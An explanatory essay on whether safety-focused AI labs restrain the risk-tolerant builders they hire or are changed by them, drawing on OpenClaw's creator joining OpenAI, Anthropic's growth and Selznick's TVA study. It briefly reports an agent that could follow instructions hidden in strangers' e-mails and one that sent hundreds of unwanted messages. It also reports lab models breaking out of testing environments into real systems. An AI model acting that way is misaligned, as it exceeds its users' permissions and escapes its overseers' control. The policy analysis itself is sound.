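# Does hiring risk-tolerant builders into a safety-focused AI lab restrain them or change the lab?

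## The question and its terms

A few companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and some of them say they exist in large part to prevent an AI catastrophe. They also compete for talent, and some of their recruits have built and released AI faster and with fewer checks than their new employer would normally allow. People who worry about AI disagree about whether such hires make the world safer. The company may make the builder more careful, or it may become less careful itself as a result of the hire.

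OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in February 2026 that it had hired Peter Steinberger, and the case shows how hard it is to tell whether such a hire restrains the builder or changes the lab. Steinberger created OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own) that works inside the user's accounts. It cleared inboxes, booked restaurants and checked people in for flights, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). Security experts thought it risky because it could read private data, communicate with the outside world and take in text from strangers. Such an agent may obey an instruction hidden in a stranger's e-mail and send the stranger the user's data. One user reported that OpenClaw "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after getting access to iMessage. On joining OpenAI, Steinberger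 wrote that the next goal was "an agent that even my mum can use", and that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

Steinberger's remark is encouraging, but it only states an intention, and the same post, which *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026) excerpts at more length, calls teaming up with OpenAI "the fastest way to bring this to everyone". To show that the move made the world safer, we would need to compare what Steinberger builds at OpenAI with what he would have built elsewhere, perhaps at Meta, since he had acquisition offers from both companies. We would also need to compare what OpenAI releases now with what it would have released without him. What would have happened without the hire is the *counterfactual*, and nobody can observe it. OpenAI launched a personal agent called dots that September, and its *Introducing dots* has sections on permissions and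 on approving the agent's actions. This fits with Steinberger having become more careful, but it fits equally well with OpenAI being careful anyway, or with OpenAI launching an agent sooner than it otherwise would have.

### The three labs

A frontier lab trains AI models at the limit of what anyone can currently build, tests them, sells access to them, and spends the revenue and its investors' money on the next one. The three labs most relevant to this question have different origins.

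OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit still controls that business, which is now a public benefit corporation. The charter of such a company commits it to a public purpose alongside profit.

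Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic expects to help through a *race to the top*, in which a careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their standards.

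Google DeepMind grew out of a London startup that Google bought in 2014 and is a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cofounder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, writing to staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. The new head reports to Alphabet's chief executive (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

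### What the words mean

A *safety-focused lab* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, says avoiding catastrophe is one of its main purposes, and has rules meant to serve that purpose. Anthropic fits this definition most clearly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit it more loosely because their public statements focus more on AI's benefits, but both have published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities.

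The definition is based on what a company says and writes down, so it does not imply praise. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao treats Anthropic's safety-first identity as a "reputational distinction" that the company emphasized to set itself apart from OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

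A *risk-tolerant builder* is an engineer, researcher or founder whose record shows a readiness to build or release AI sooner and with fewer checks than is normal at the hiring lab. The label is relative to the lab, so the same person could be risk-tolerant at one and ordinary at another. It also describes a record, which is easier to establish than a temperament. In an interview for the podcast episode *The creator of Clawd* (Clawdbot was an early name for OpenClaw), Steinberger said "I ship code I don't read". According to the episode notes, he made more than 6,600 commits, or saved changes to code, in January 2026 alone. Few large companies would describe shipping unread code as their standard for a product with access to people's e-mail. But this was a personal project by, in his words, "one dude sitting at home having fun", and it doesn't show what he thinks about AI catastrophe, since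 someone can be relaxed about bugs and still be very worried about catastrophe.

An *acquihire* is a deal made mainly to hire a startup's staff, with or without buying the company. Steinberger's move is a borderline case because OpenAI hired him, while OpenClaw was to go to a new independent foundation, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the day of the announcement.

*Moderation* means that hires take fewer risks inside the lab than they would have taken elsewhere. *Capture* means that hiring them causes the lab's decisions to move towards their tolerance for risk. A lab can also grow less careful for reasons unrelated to its recruits, which does not count as capture.

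Two further terms describe how a whole workforce shifts. *Socialisation* is the process by which newcomers take on an organisation's beliefs and habits. *Dilution* is the fall in the share of staff who hold the original beliefs as new people join. Suppose a lab has 200 employees, all of whom joined out of concern about catastrophe, and it hires 800 more, half of whom share that concern. The share of staff who hold it falls from 100% to 60%. If half of the remaining 400 then adopt it through socialisation, the share rises to 80%. Hiring people with no strong view on the matter is enough to cause dilution, even if none of them are risk-tolerant builders, which makes it a concern for a company such as Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees.

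### Four outcomes

Arguments about these hires often run together four different results:

- The person changes and the lab does not. The builder works to the lab's standards and releases things later, or with more limits, than they would have elsewhere.
- The lab changes and the person does not. The builder carries on as before, and the lab's standards drift towards theirs.
- Both change. They meet somewhere in between.
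- Neither changes, and the lab merely builds faster. The builder was already willing to work within the rules, the rules stay as they were, and the lab now has one more very productive engineer.

The last of these gets the least attention, although it may be the closest to what labs intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that the work would "quickly become core to our product offerings". Gizmodo's *OpenAI just hired the OpenClaw guy* described the hire as OpenAI's attempt to regain momentum after public interest had shifted from chatbots to agents. Whether a faster lab is good depends on what one thinks of the lab. Someone who accepts the race to the top may welcome a stronger Anthropic, while someone who wants all frontier development to slow down will consider the extra speed harmful even if nobody's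 standards have slipped.

Moderation and capture can happen together because moderation is measured against what the builder would have done alone, and capture against what the lab did before the hire. In a hypothetical case, a builder working alone would test an agent for two weeks before releasing it, while the lab usually tests for ten. After the hire, the builder's team tests for six weeks, and other teams, seeing that six was acceptable, cut their own testing to eight. The builder has moderated and the lab has also been captured, so both camps could cite this lab as proof.

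Even if a lab restrains the builders it hires, the public may not be safer, because a large lab reaches far more people than one programmer does. If the lab's checks halve the chance that an agent harms any given user, but the lab puts the agent in front of ten times as many users, the expected number of people harmed goes up fivefold. OpenClaw's early users were largely enthusiasts. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Unless that claw is the famous OpenClaw*, judged it "not ready for prime time, especially on the safety side" but fine for tinkering if users gave it access only to things they wouldn't mind losing. An agent meant for general users, such as Steinberger's mum, has to be much safer than that to avoid doing more harm in total.

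### What an outsider can look for

Outsiders cannot see attitudes, but they can sometimes see decisions.

| Sign | Would suggest moderation | Would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | The hire's product has limits that their earlier work lacked | The lab releases kinds of product it used to hold back |
| Delays | The hire's team postpones a launch to fix a safety problem | The lab stops postponing launches for safety reasons |
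| Safety budgets | The hire's team spends more on testing than it did before | Safety teams get a smaller share of staff and computing power |
| Promotions | Newcomers who follow the rules rise | People who ship fast rise past people who raise objections |
| Rewritten policies | The old rules stay in force and cover the hire's work | The lab loosens a rule at the hires' urging |
| Who leaves | Hires who dislike the rules quit | Long-serving safety staff quit and blame the newcomers' influence |

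If the lab is only building faster, its output and spending rise but nothing in the table changes. In October 2026, Steinberger claimed to have used $10 million of tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models) in a month, as Cawley reported in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026). His claim suggests a lot of activity and spending, but it doesn't show how careful the activity was.

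Each of these signs has innocent or unrelated explanations. By August 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, and Nolan lists the delay among the company's troubles, alongside the loss of senior researchers. A delay therefore counts as caution only when someone gives a safety reason for it. Rewritten commitments can also have other causes. OpenAI rephrased its mission in 2019, when it took on investors. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* attributes that year's change of structure to the cost of computing power and talent, and gives an estimate of around $10 billion to build AGI. If that account is right, the need for money drove the change, and recruits contributed to it mainly by adding to the expense.

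Departures are perhaps the easiest sign to overinterpret. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it was reckless to go on developing advanced AI. Both departures are evidence that some safety-minded people were dissatisfied with their employer. But Coxon objected to the company's whole course, which its founders set, and that objection would have applied whoever else worked there. Labs disclose so little about safety budgets and promotions that outsiders mostly have to rely on what former employees choose to tell reporters.

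The hire's own attitude is even harder to observe. People's statements when they join a company are partly public relations for themselves and their new employer. Their earlier conduct reflects their circumstances as well as their character, because a programmer working alone has no legal department, no review board and much less to lose. Inside the company, decisions are collective and confidential, so an outsider who sees an approval step in a product cannot tell whether the new hire proposed, accepted or opposed it.

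Selection also makes it harder to tell whether a lab has moderated the builders it hires. Some labs hold a *culture interview*, which tests a candidate's values and commitment to the mission. If it works, the builders who get through already agreed with the lab. Their later good behaviour would look like moderation even though they hadn't changed their minds.

### Where the sides part

Supporters of such hiring hold that a cautious lab's rules, reviewers and colleagues make builders take fewer risks than they would elsewhere. Opponents hold that the builders keep their habits, gain influence by shipping successful products and shift the lab's decisions towards their own tolerance for risk. A third camp thinks both sides exaggerate the importance of recruits, because founders, investors and competitors determine how much risk a lab takes, and it would take about as much with different engineers.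 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave the third view some support when he left in August 2026 to cofound a company. Dean said that being outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

Supporters and opponents disagree mainly about whether the newcomers adapt to the lab or the lab adapts to them. The answer depends on how quickly the lab is growing, how much authority the newcomers receive, and whether written rules survive once following them means giving up something the lab wants. The third camp disagrees with both about whether anyone below the top of the company, new or old, decides much about risk. Supporters must also say what the builder would have done if the lab hadn't hired them. If the builder would have lost interest, or gone to a company at least as careful, there was no extra risk for the lab to moderate.

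## The case that a cautious lab restrains the builders it hires

The case for hiring risk-tolerant builders into a safety-focused lab rests on four premises:

1. The builder will build AI somewhere, whether or not the lab hires them.
2. Colleagues, reviews and rules inside the lab limit what the builder does.
3. The lab's own standards survive the hire.
4. The lab uses the strength it gains for caution, or to influence other companies and governments.

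If all four are true, the hire makes the world safer. It might still do so if only some are true, because a hire can help in two separate ways. The lab may make the builder less dangerous, which requires that the builder would otherwise have built AI elsewhere and that the lab does limit them. Or the builder may make a careful lab stronger, which helps only if the lab uses its strength well. So a builder who would otherwise have retired might still be worth hiring, and a lab that doesn't use its extra strength well might still do good by keeping a careless founder from building AI at a less careful company. In either case, the benefit has to outweigh any harm the hire does, such as speeding up a race.

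The case relies much more heavily on the premise that the lab's standards survive, because both benefits depend on the lab being more careful than the alternatives. A large change in the builder might justify a small drop in standards, but that drop could affect everything the lab releases. This premise also depends on the one about limits, because if a builder can release products from inside the lab with as few checks as before, the lab is already releasing products with few checks.

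### Who makes the argument

Nobody prominent seems to have set out all four premises as an argument about builders, so this version is assembled from parts. The closest statement is a short blog post, *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*. It argues that people who work on capabilities (making AI models more powerful) should go to Anthropic if they can't be persuaded to work on safety or leave AI, with Google DeepMind as second choice. Its reasons are that both companies have safety teams, a better safety culture and many safety-conscious staff, and do expensive things to show that they care.

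The first premise is that these people will build AI regardless, and the lab's safety teams and colleagues supply part of the second. But the post takes the lab's culture as given and doesn't consider what would happen to it if many such people followed the advice. Its comparison with OpenAI is also shaky, because it relies on the writer's tentative belief that OpenAI had no safety team, and David Robinson worked on one there.

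Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more general reason to think the employer matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, the same engineer doing the same work adds less risk at a company that tests thoroughly and sometimes holds models back. Opponents of these hires can use the same argument, because it also implies that who the builders are matters a great deal.

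### Why a cautious lab wants the strongest builders

The fourth premise, about using strength well, comes from Amodei's theory of the race to the top. Amodei restated the theory on October 21, 2026 in a post on X replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised how Anthropic responded to a backlash over its leaked draft AI safety bill, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026).

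*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine complaints, including an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top, which had been Anthropic's strategy for years. He wrote that the forces driving it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly.

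A safety-focused company might have more influence on safety if it builds leading models. Rivals can dismiss the safety rules of a company that is far behind, or even blame the rules for its position. Governments are more likely to believe a warning about dangerous models from a company that has built them. A lead also gives a company time to be cautious. Amodei lists holding back Anthropic's Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 among the safety decisions that put the company at a disadvantage. He said the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months.

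If influence depends on being at the frontier, staying there becomes part of the safety plan, and that takes a lot of engineering. Nick Joseph has led Anthropic's team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that coming up with a new model design might take an hour, implementing it a week, and analysing the results a few days. Faster code gets more training out of the same chips, which means a better model. Joseph guessed that 60% or 70% of the team were stronger in engineering than in research, and he was most excited about hiring more people like that. For some jobs, such as making custom chips run efficiently, candidates needed deep knowledge of hardware but not much knowledge of AI.

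Not everyone with those skills will have spent years worrying about catastrophe, and some of the best will have made their names by shipping fast. So the race to the top gives a lab a reason to recruit well beyond the people who already share its fears. This is in tension with Joseph's own pitch for Anthropic, that a team achieves far more when everyone in it "trusts each other, deeply shares the same goals". A lab that hires for speed alone may lose some of that trust and some of those shared goals.

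The best recent example of the strategy influencing rivals dates from September 2026, when Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier and proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Within hours, Sam Altman called it a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). This is an unusually clear case of one lab's promise prompting another's, but Altman's reply was only a promise.

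*Two Anthropics*, a critical essay, objects that rivals' similar safety frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, since all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators. That seems a good reason not to credit Anthropic with the gradual spread of written safety policies. The objection is weaker when the evidence is a reply that came within hours and mentioned Amodei by name.

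Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would want the strongest engineers for purely commercial reasons, so hiring them is little evidence that it will use them for caution.

### How a lab could restrain a builder

A cautious lab can restrain a builder by changing their mind. In a lab where many people expect AI to be dangerous, a newcomer hears the arguments over lunch and in design reviews, often from engineers they respect. Joseph's history suggests that this can work on a sceptic, but it may take years, during which a builder can release a lot of software. Joseph first heard the arguments as an intern at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and left thinking "these people are crazy". Joseph came away from each of many later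 debates feeling beaten but not fully convinced, and took a few years to decide that the case was strong enough to justify working in AI.

The lab's control over computers and approvals works faster, because a lab that decides who gets chips and which products are released can make a builder wait without persuading them. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips working together. Joseph described these clusters as huge, dedicated investments that Anthropic helps its cloud providers design. An engineer who leaves can't take one to a new job.

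A cautious lab can also stop its staff's work after it has begun. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The companies paused this work after the harm they wanted to prevent had occurred.

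This control has limits:

- It is weaker over people who build applications than over people who train models. Peter Steinberger made OpenClaw at home without a giant cluster, and someone who can do that can quit and do it again.
- The lab's resources restrain a builder only if the lab is prepared to withhold them. The $10 million of tokens that Steinberger claimed to have used in a month, in Cawley's report, would come to $120 million over a year, far more than most independent programmers could pay. OpenAI could cut that off. As long as it keeps paying, it amplifies whatever care or carelessness Steinberger brings to the work.
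- Approvals are only as strict as the lab's current rules. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links safeguards to how dangerous its models have become. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A lab can also offer safety expertise that a small startup doesn't have. In the reply to Calvin, Amodei said Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. A five-person startup is unlikely to run trials like that. A builder inside the lab can read the results and ask the staff who ran them what to do.

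Outsiders get some of this knowledge anyway. Joseph said that Anthropic publishes its safety research, and that a competent person could reimplement many conference papers in about a week. But Anthropic had held back details of its production models, and Joseph's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that getting a method to work often means talking to the people who developed it. This expertise should help most with builders who take risks because they don't know how to avoid them. It will do little to restrain builders who understand the risks and don't mind them, so the lab has to rely on its power to say no to them.

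### Builders who became more cautious

Several people have described becoming more worried about AI, but it is much harder to find a risk-tolerant builder who says that joining a cautious lab made them more careful.

Joseph's change of mind came before joining any safety-focused lab. Staff at GiveWell and 80,000 Hours did much of the persuading. For part of that time Joseph worked at Vicarious, an AI company that had turned towards robotics, which later let Joseph spend half of each week reading safety papers. After two rejections, Joseph got a job on OpenAI's safety team, then followed most of the team's leaders to Anthropic. There, Joseph found they could contribute most by making models train faster. Joseph had gone into the field to work on safety and ended up running the team that trains a frontier lab's models. People who believe in the race to the top will consider that a form of safety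 work, while sceptics will think Joseph gave up safety research to become a builder.

Amodei says he trained as a biologist and entered AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research. He says he quickly saw that AI would also bring serious risks, and by 2016 he was working on them. Anthropic did not yet exist, so its culture can't have caused his turn to working on risks.

Steinberger is a better example of a risk-tolerant builder than either of them. But he was announcing his move to OpenAI when he said that a safe agent for his mum would need a lot more thought, so nobody there had yet had much chance to influence him as a colleague.

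The lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that labs fail to moderate builders. People rarely publish essays about becoming more careful at work, and confidentiality rules would keep out the most interesting details. People who become alarmed may also leave. Fortune reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Whether or not Coxon became alarmed while at Anthropic, a lab that keeps losing its most worried staff loses the colleagues who were supposed to persuade builders to be more careful.

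### The older argument about safety-minded recruits

There is a longer-running debate about whether people who worry about AI should work at the labs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* says that such a job is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these roles might be extremely harmful.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains in detail why he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He puts the chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose that risk.

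He joined Anthropic anyway, for two main reasons. He thinks it probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company is well placed to study the most capable models, set an example for the industry and give governments credible evidence of danger. He also thinks his own work there could be good even if the company as a whole were not.

The argument from Anthropic's overall effect also applies fairly well to builders. If a strong Anthropic is good for the world, an engineer who strengthens it does some good, whatever they believe about catastrophe. But Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would be very expensive. The same caution should apply to the premise that a lab will use its added strength for safety.

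Carlsmith's argument from his own work mostly doesn't apply to builders hired for speed. He accepts that a new employee mainly strengthens whatever the company is already doing, and that the employee's particular work can outweigh this by pushing in a better direction. Designing Claude's constitution might do that, but making training run 10% faster speeds up what the company is already doing. If Carlsmith is wrong about Anthropic and the company is harmful, he could still be right to join it, while a builder hired for speed would only make it more effective.

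The builder argument has one advantage over Carlsmith's, because hiring a builder might prevent something dangerous, depending on what they would otherwise have done. If Carlsmith had turned the job down, he would presumably have carried on with safety research somewhere else, so hiring him didn't prevent anything dangerous.

Carlsmith worried that working at Anthropic would distort his views, because people tend to absorb the opinions of those around them. If he is right about that tendency, a careless builder surrounded by careful colleagues should become more careful, though the colleagues are just as open to the builder's influence.

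His worry about money applies to builders without any such upside. Employees who own shares in a lab stand to lose money when it gives up revenue for safety, and someone who never thought the danger was serious has less reason to accept the loss.

Carlsmith believes that the only good justification for trying to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else may do it otherwise. He adds that people can abuse this justification, such as by saying that others will build it anyway and "I want to be part of the action". A lab's recruiters face the same difficulty in judging whether a builder would otherwise join a less careful competitor, because a builder who wants the job has an incentive to let them think so.

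## The case that the builders change the lab

Opponents of these hires expect the lab to change more than the builder does. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic study of outsiders changing an organisation from within. It is about the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in one of the poorest parts of the United States. Selznick defined *co-optation* as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence. An organisation does this to stop outsiders opposing it, but they may use their new positions to change what it does.

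### How farm interests changed the TVA

Congress created TVA in 1933 and gave it many jobs. The Social Welfare History Project lists river navigation, flood control, replanting forests and improving poor farmland among them. Private power companies fought the agency, and many people in the valley were wary of federal officials. Selznick's account of what TVA did about this goes roughly as follows:

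1. TVA adopted a "grass roots" policy of working through institutions that already existed in the valley.
2. For its farm programme it chose the states' agricultural colleges, which had advisers in the counties. The advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.
3. TVA paid the colleges to run the programme, and filled its own agricultural department with people who shared their views.
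4. The colleges and the Farm Bureau defended TVA in political fights, so TVA had good reason to keep them happy.
5. The agricultural department then pressed its allies' views on matters well beyond farming advice.

The clearest result was that TVA reversed its policy on the land around the reservoirs. In 1936 its board told Congress that this land was "a protective belt" and that permanent control of it was "a matter of critical importance". The agricultural staff disliked taking farmland out of private hands, and TVA moved towards buying as little of it as possible. TVA also resisted the work of two other federal agencies in the valley, one that promoted soil conservation and one that helped poor farmers.

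TVA's farm policy might have been conservative whichever local partners it chose, because Harcourt Morgan, one of its three original directors, oversaw the farm programme. Morgan was a former president of the University of Tennessee, and Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes him as "disinclined toward TVA programs that would provoke dangerous hostility" from large landowners and white racists. Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) reanalysed the same history and stressed conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". So scholars of TVA also disagree about how much of the change came from the outsiders it took in.

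### What carries over to an AI lab

Like TVA, a lab that hires a well-known builder brings in someone whose views differ from its own, puts them in charge of part of its work and comes to depend on what they produce. TVA's official purposes stayed much the same while its land policy reversed, and a lab's mission statement could likewise stay the same while its decisions changed greatly.

The biggest difference is that the farm interests held political power outside TVA. They had allies in Congress and staff across the valley, and could have damaged TVA. The county advisers also worked for the colleges, whereas a lab pays its builders, controls their access to computers and can fire them. A builder who joins a lab has little outside power, and usually the most they can threaten is to leave for a competitor or start one.

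The farm interests were also organised. *Missing in Action* (2015), a paper on Selznick's legacy, describes a recurring concern in his work that interest groups divert an organisation from its goals. A lab's recruits, by contrast, mostly arrive one at a time, from different companies, and may agree on very little.

Labs also hire builders mostly for their skills, not to stop them attacking the lab, so most of these hires aren't co-optation in Selznick's sense. Hiring a founder who has a loyal team and a popular product comes closer, especially if the lab wants to keep them away from a rival. Even then, the founder may get a grand title but little influence. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter that builds on Selznick, considers leaders who invite others to share power but keep it themselves.

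Selznick's study is good evidence that outsiders can redirect an organisation from within, but we can't infer from one agency how often this happens. Without a lobby behind them, recruits need another source of influence to capture a lab. That influence could plausibly come from their numbers, their authority over products and budgets, revenue that makes their teams indispensable, a change in how the lab measures success, or the exit of cautious staff.

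### Numbers

A lab that grows quickly will probably run out of qualified recruits who already worry about catastrophe. Hiring people who don't can weaken its checks even if they don't push for any changes. Many safety habits depend on somebody objecting, and the chance that nobody does can rise steeply as the share of worried staff falls. Suppose three randomly chosen engineers review each launch, and a launch gets a careful review if at least one of them is worried. If 90% of staff are worried, one launch in a thousand goes without one. At 50% it is one in eight, and at 30% about one in three.

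If the builders were changing the lab, objections would become rarer first in the teams that had grown fastest. Recent and long-serving employees would also disagree in staff surveys about when to delay a launch.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that Anthropic's median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He is an outsider and based the estimate on the company's age and growth. If he is about right, half the staff arrived in 2026, though we can't infer from that what they believe.

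Recent hires could also gain formal power over the lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake that is supposed to help keep Anthropic to its public purpose. As recent hires become a larger share of employees, they gain a larger share of that power, although on this reading they can't use it without the founders.

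### Authority over products and budgets

One senior recruit can matter more than many junior ones. The lab gives a successful builder a product and a budget, and the builder decides what to make and when it is ready. Safety staff then have to argue against a plan that already has a launch date. The builder also hires and promotes people, and may favour those who work similarly. If the product does well, other teams copy the builder's methods. Research on misconduct among financial advisers suggests that bad habits can also spread between colleagues without a manager's help.

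The lab would then loosen its standards for particular people. An exception it made for one builder's product would later appear in other products, and reviewers would start losing the kind of dispute they used to win.

Recruits may now have more scope to change a lab than they used to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that junior technical staff made up a smaller share of its hires and that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Someone who joins such a company may direct a lot of work with little supervision, which makes their attitude to risk more important. But managers who look for good judgment may turn away the most careless candidates.

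Anthropic's recruits have little formal authority at the top of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the trust can elect a majority of the board. Employees get a special class of shares with votes only on limited matters. A builder therefore gains authority only if the founders, or managers who answer to them, grant it.

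### Revenue

A builder's product may earn so much that the lab comes to depend on the revenue. The lab then signs contracts for chips and data centres on the assumption that the revenue will continue, so delaying the product would put those contracts at risk. Other managers know what a delay would cost and stop asking for one, so the product team no longer has to win arguments about safety.

Anthropic depends heavily on its revenue. EconoTimes, citing the prospectus, reported that the company had taken in $33.2 billion over nine months and had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. But revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and the company had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a product for a few months, but giving up growth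 for several years would be much harder.

If a lab delays small products for safety fixes but always launches its biggest earners on time, it is probably basing launch decisions on revenue. Anthropic's months-long delay in releasing its Mythos-class models is evidence against this, at least for early 2026.

Much of this pressure also comes from the founders' decisions to sign such large contracts and would exist whoever built the products, so at most part of it is due to the builders capturing the lab.

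### A changed measure of success

A lab can count its users but not the catastrophes it has prevented. Builders are used to working with numbers like user counts, and a lab with a vague long-term goal may find such numbers useful. Managers start asking every team for them, and people whose numbers look good get promoted. After a few years, staff may sincerely believe that growth is the mission, or that it proves the mission is going well.

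Something similar happened at TVA. By 1959 it was spending about $187 million a year on operating its power programme and about $29 million on everything else. *TVA After 40 Years* describes how its commitment to cheap energy later brought it into conflict with many of its old conservationist friends, as it became the world's largest buyer of strip-mined coal. The farm interests don't seem to have caused this. TVA had wanted to supply cheap power since its early years, and its success in doing so was easy to measure, so an organisation can drift in this way without newcomers.

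People have accused AI labs of this. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". One of Nathan Calvin's nine complaints was about a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei agreed the company could have handled this better. If staff believe the comment, they will treat being first as a measure of safety.

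Promotions would be the best evidence of whether the builders had changed the lab. If the lab still judged its work by safety, cancelling a launch would sometimes help a person's career.

### The exit of cautious staff

A lab can become less cautious without anyone changing their mind. Cautious employees lose some arguments, and the most worried of them quit. Those who remain have fewer allies, lose more arguments and have more reason to quit.

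One departure can lead to many more. Suppose a team has five cautious engineers. The first would stay whatever happened. The second would stay only with at least one cautious colleague, the third with at least two, the fourth with at least three, and the fifth with at least four. All five are content at first, because each has four cautious colleagues. Then the first moves away for family reasons. The others now have three cautious colleagues each, so the fifth quits. That leaves the rest with two each, so the fourth quits, and then the third and the second quit in the same way.

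A real lab would replace some of the people who left with others who were just as worried, which would slow or stop the process. The outcome therefore depends on whom the lab hires next as well as on who has left. If risk-tolerant recruits had started the process, departures would cluster after a particular appointment or decision, and the people leaving would mention it.

### Who blames the recruits, and who blames the leaders

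In November 2026, Fortune published the most direct charge that growth has weakened a lab's culture. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told its reporter, Nolan, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of building AI that puts safety and people at the centre.

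This is a fairly mild charge from a handful of unnamed people, and people with complaints are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. The charge fits the numbers route best. But Anthropic gained big customers, huge contracts and a stock market listing as it grew, and any of those could have had the same effect.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the company in late 2022 and early 2023, though Vendrov warns that it is one junior employee's experience, written from memory. A recruiter asked Vendrov about pledging to donate two-thirds of any equity, adding that all the cofounders had done so. The question might well discourage someone mainly after money. But even then, not everyone Anthropic wanted was a career safety researcher, since Vendrov was still tired from running a startup.

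Other critics blame the people in charge. A former employee who left Anthropic in 2026 told the Washington Post that staff think of themselves as the responsible ones, and conclude that "it's responsible to acquire more power". The Post, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), traces the company's shared beliefs to Amodei's essays, memos and twice-monthly talks. A newcomer who picks up those beliefs has adapted to the lab, and this critic sees that adaptation as part of the problem.

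Calvin's complaints, including the one about the loosened scaling policy, are also about company decisions. Amodei traced many of them to the race to the top, a strategy that took shape before most of the staff arrived. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, described the company's safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to The State of AI.

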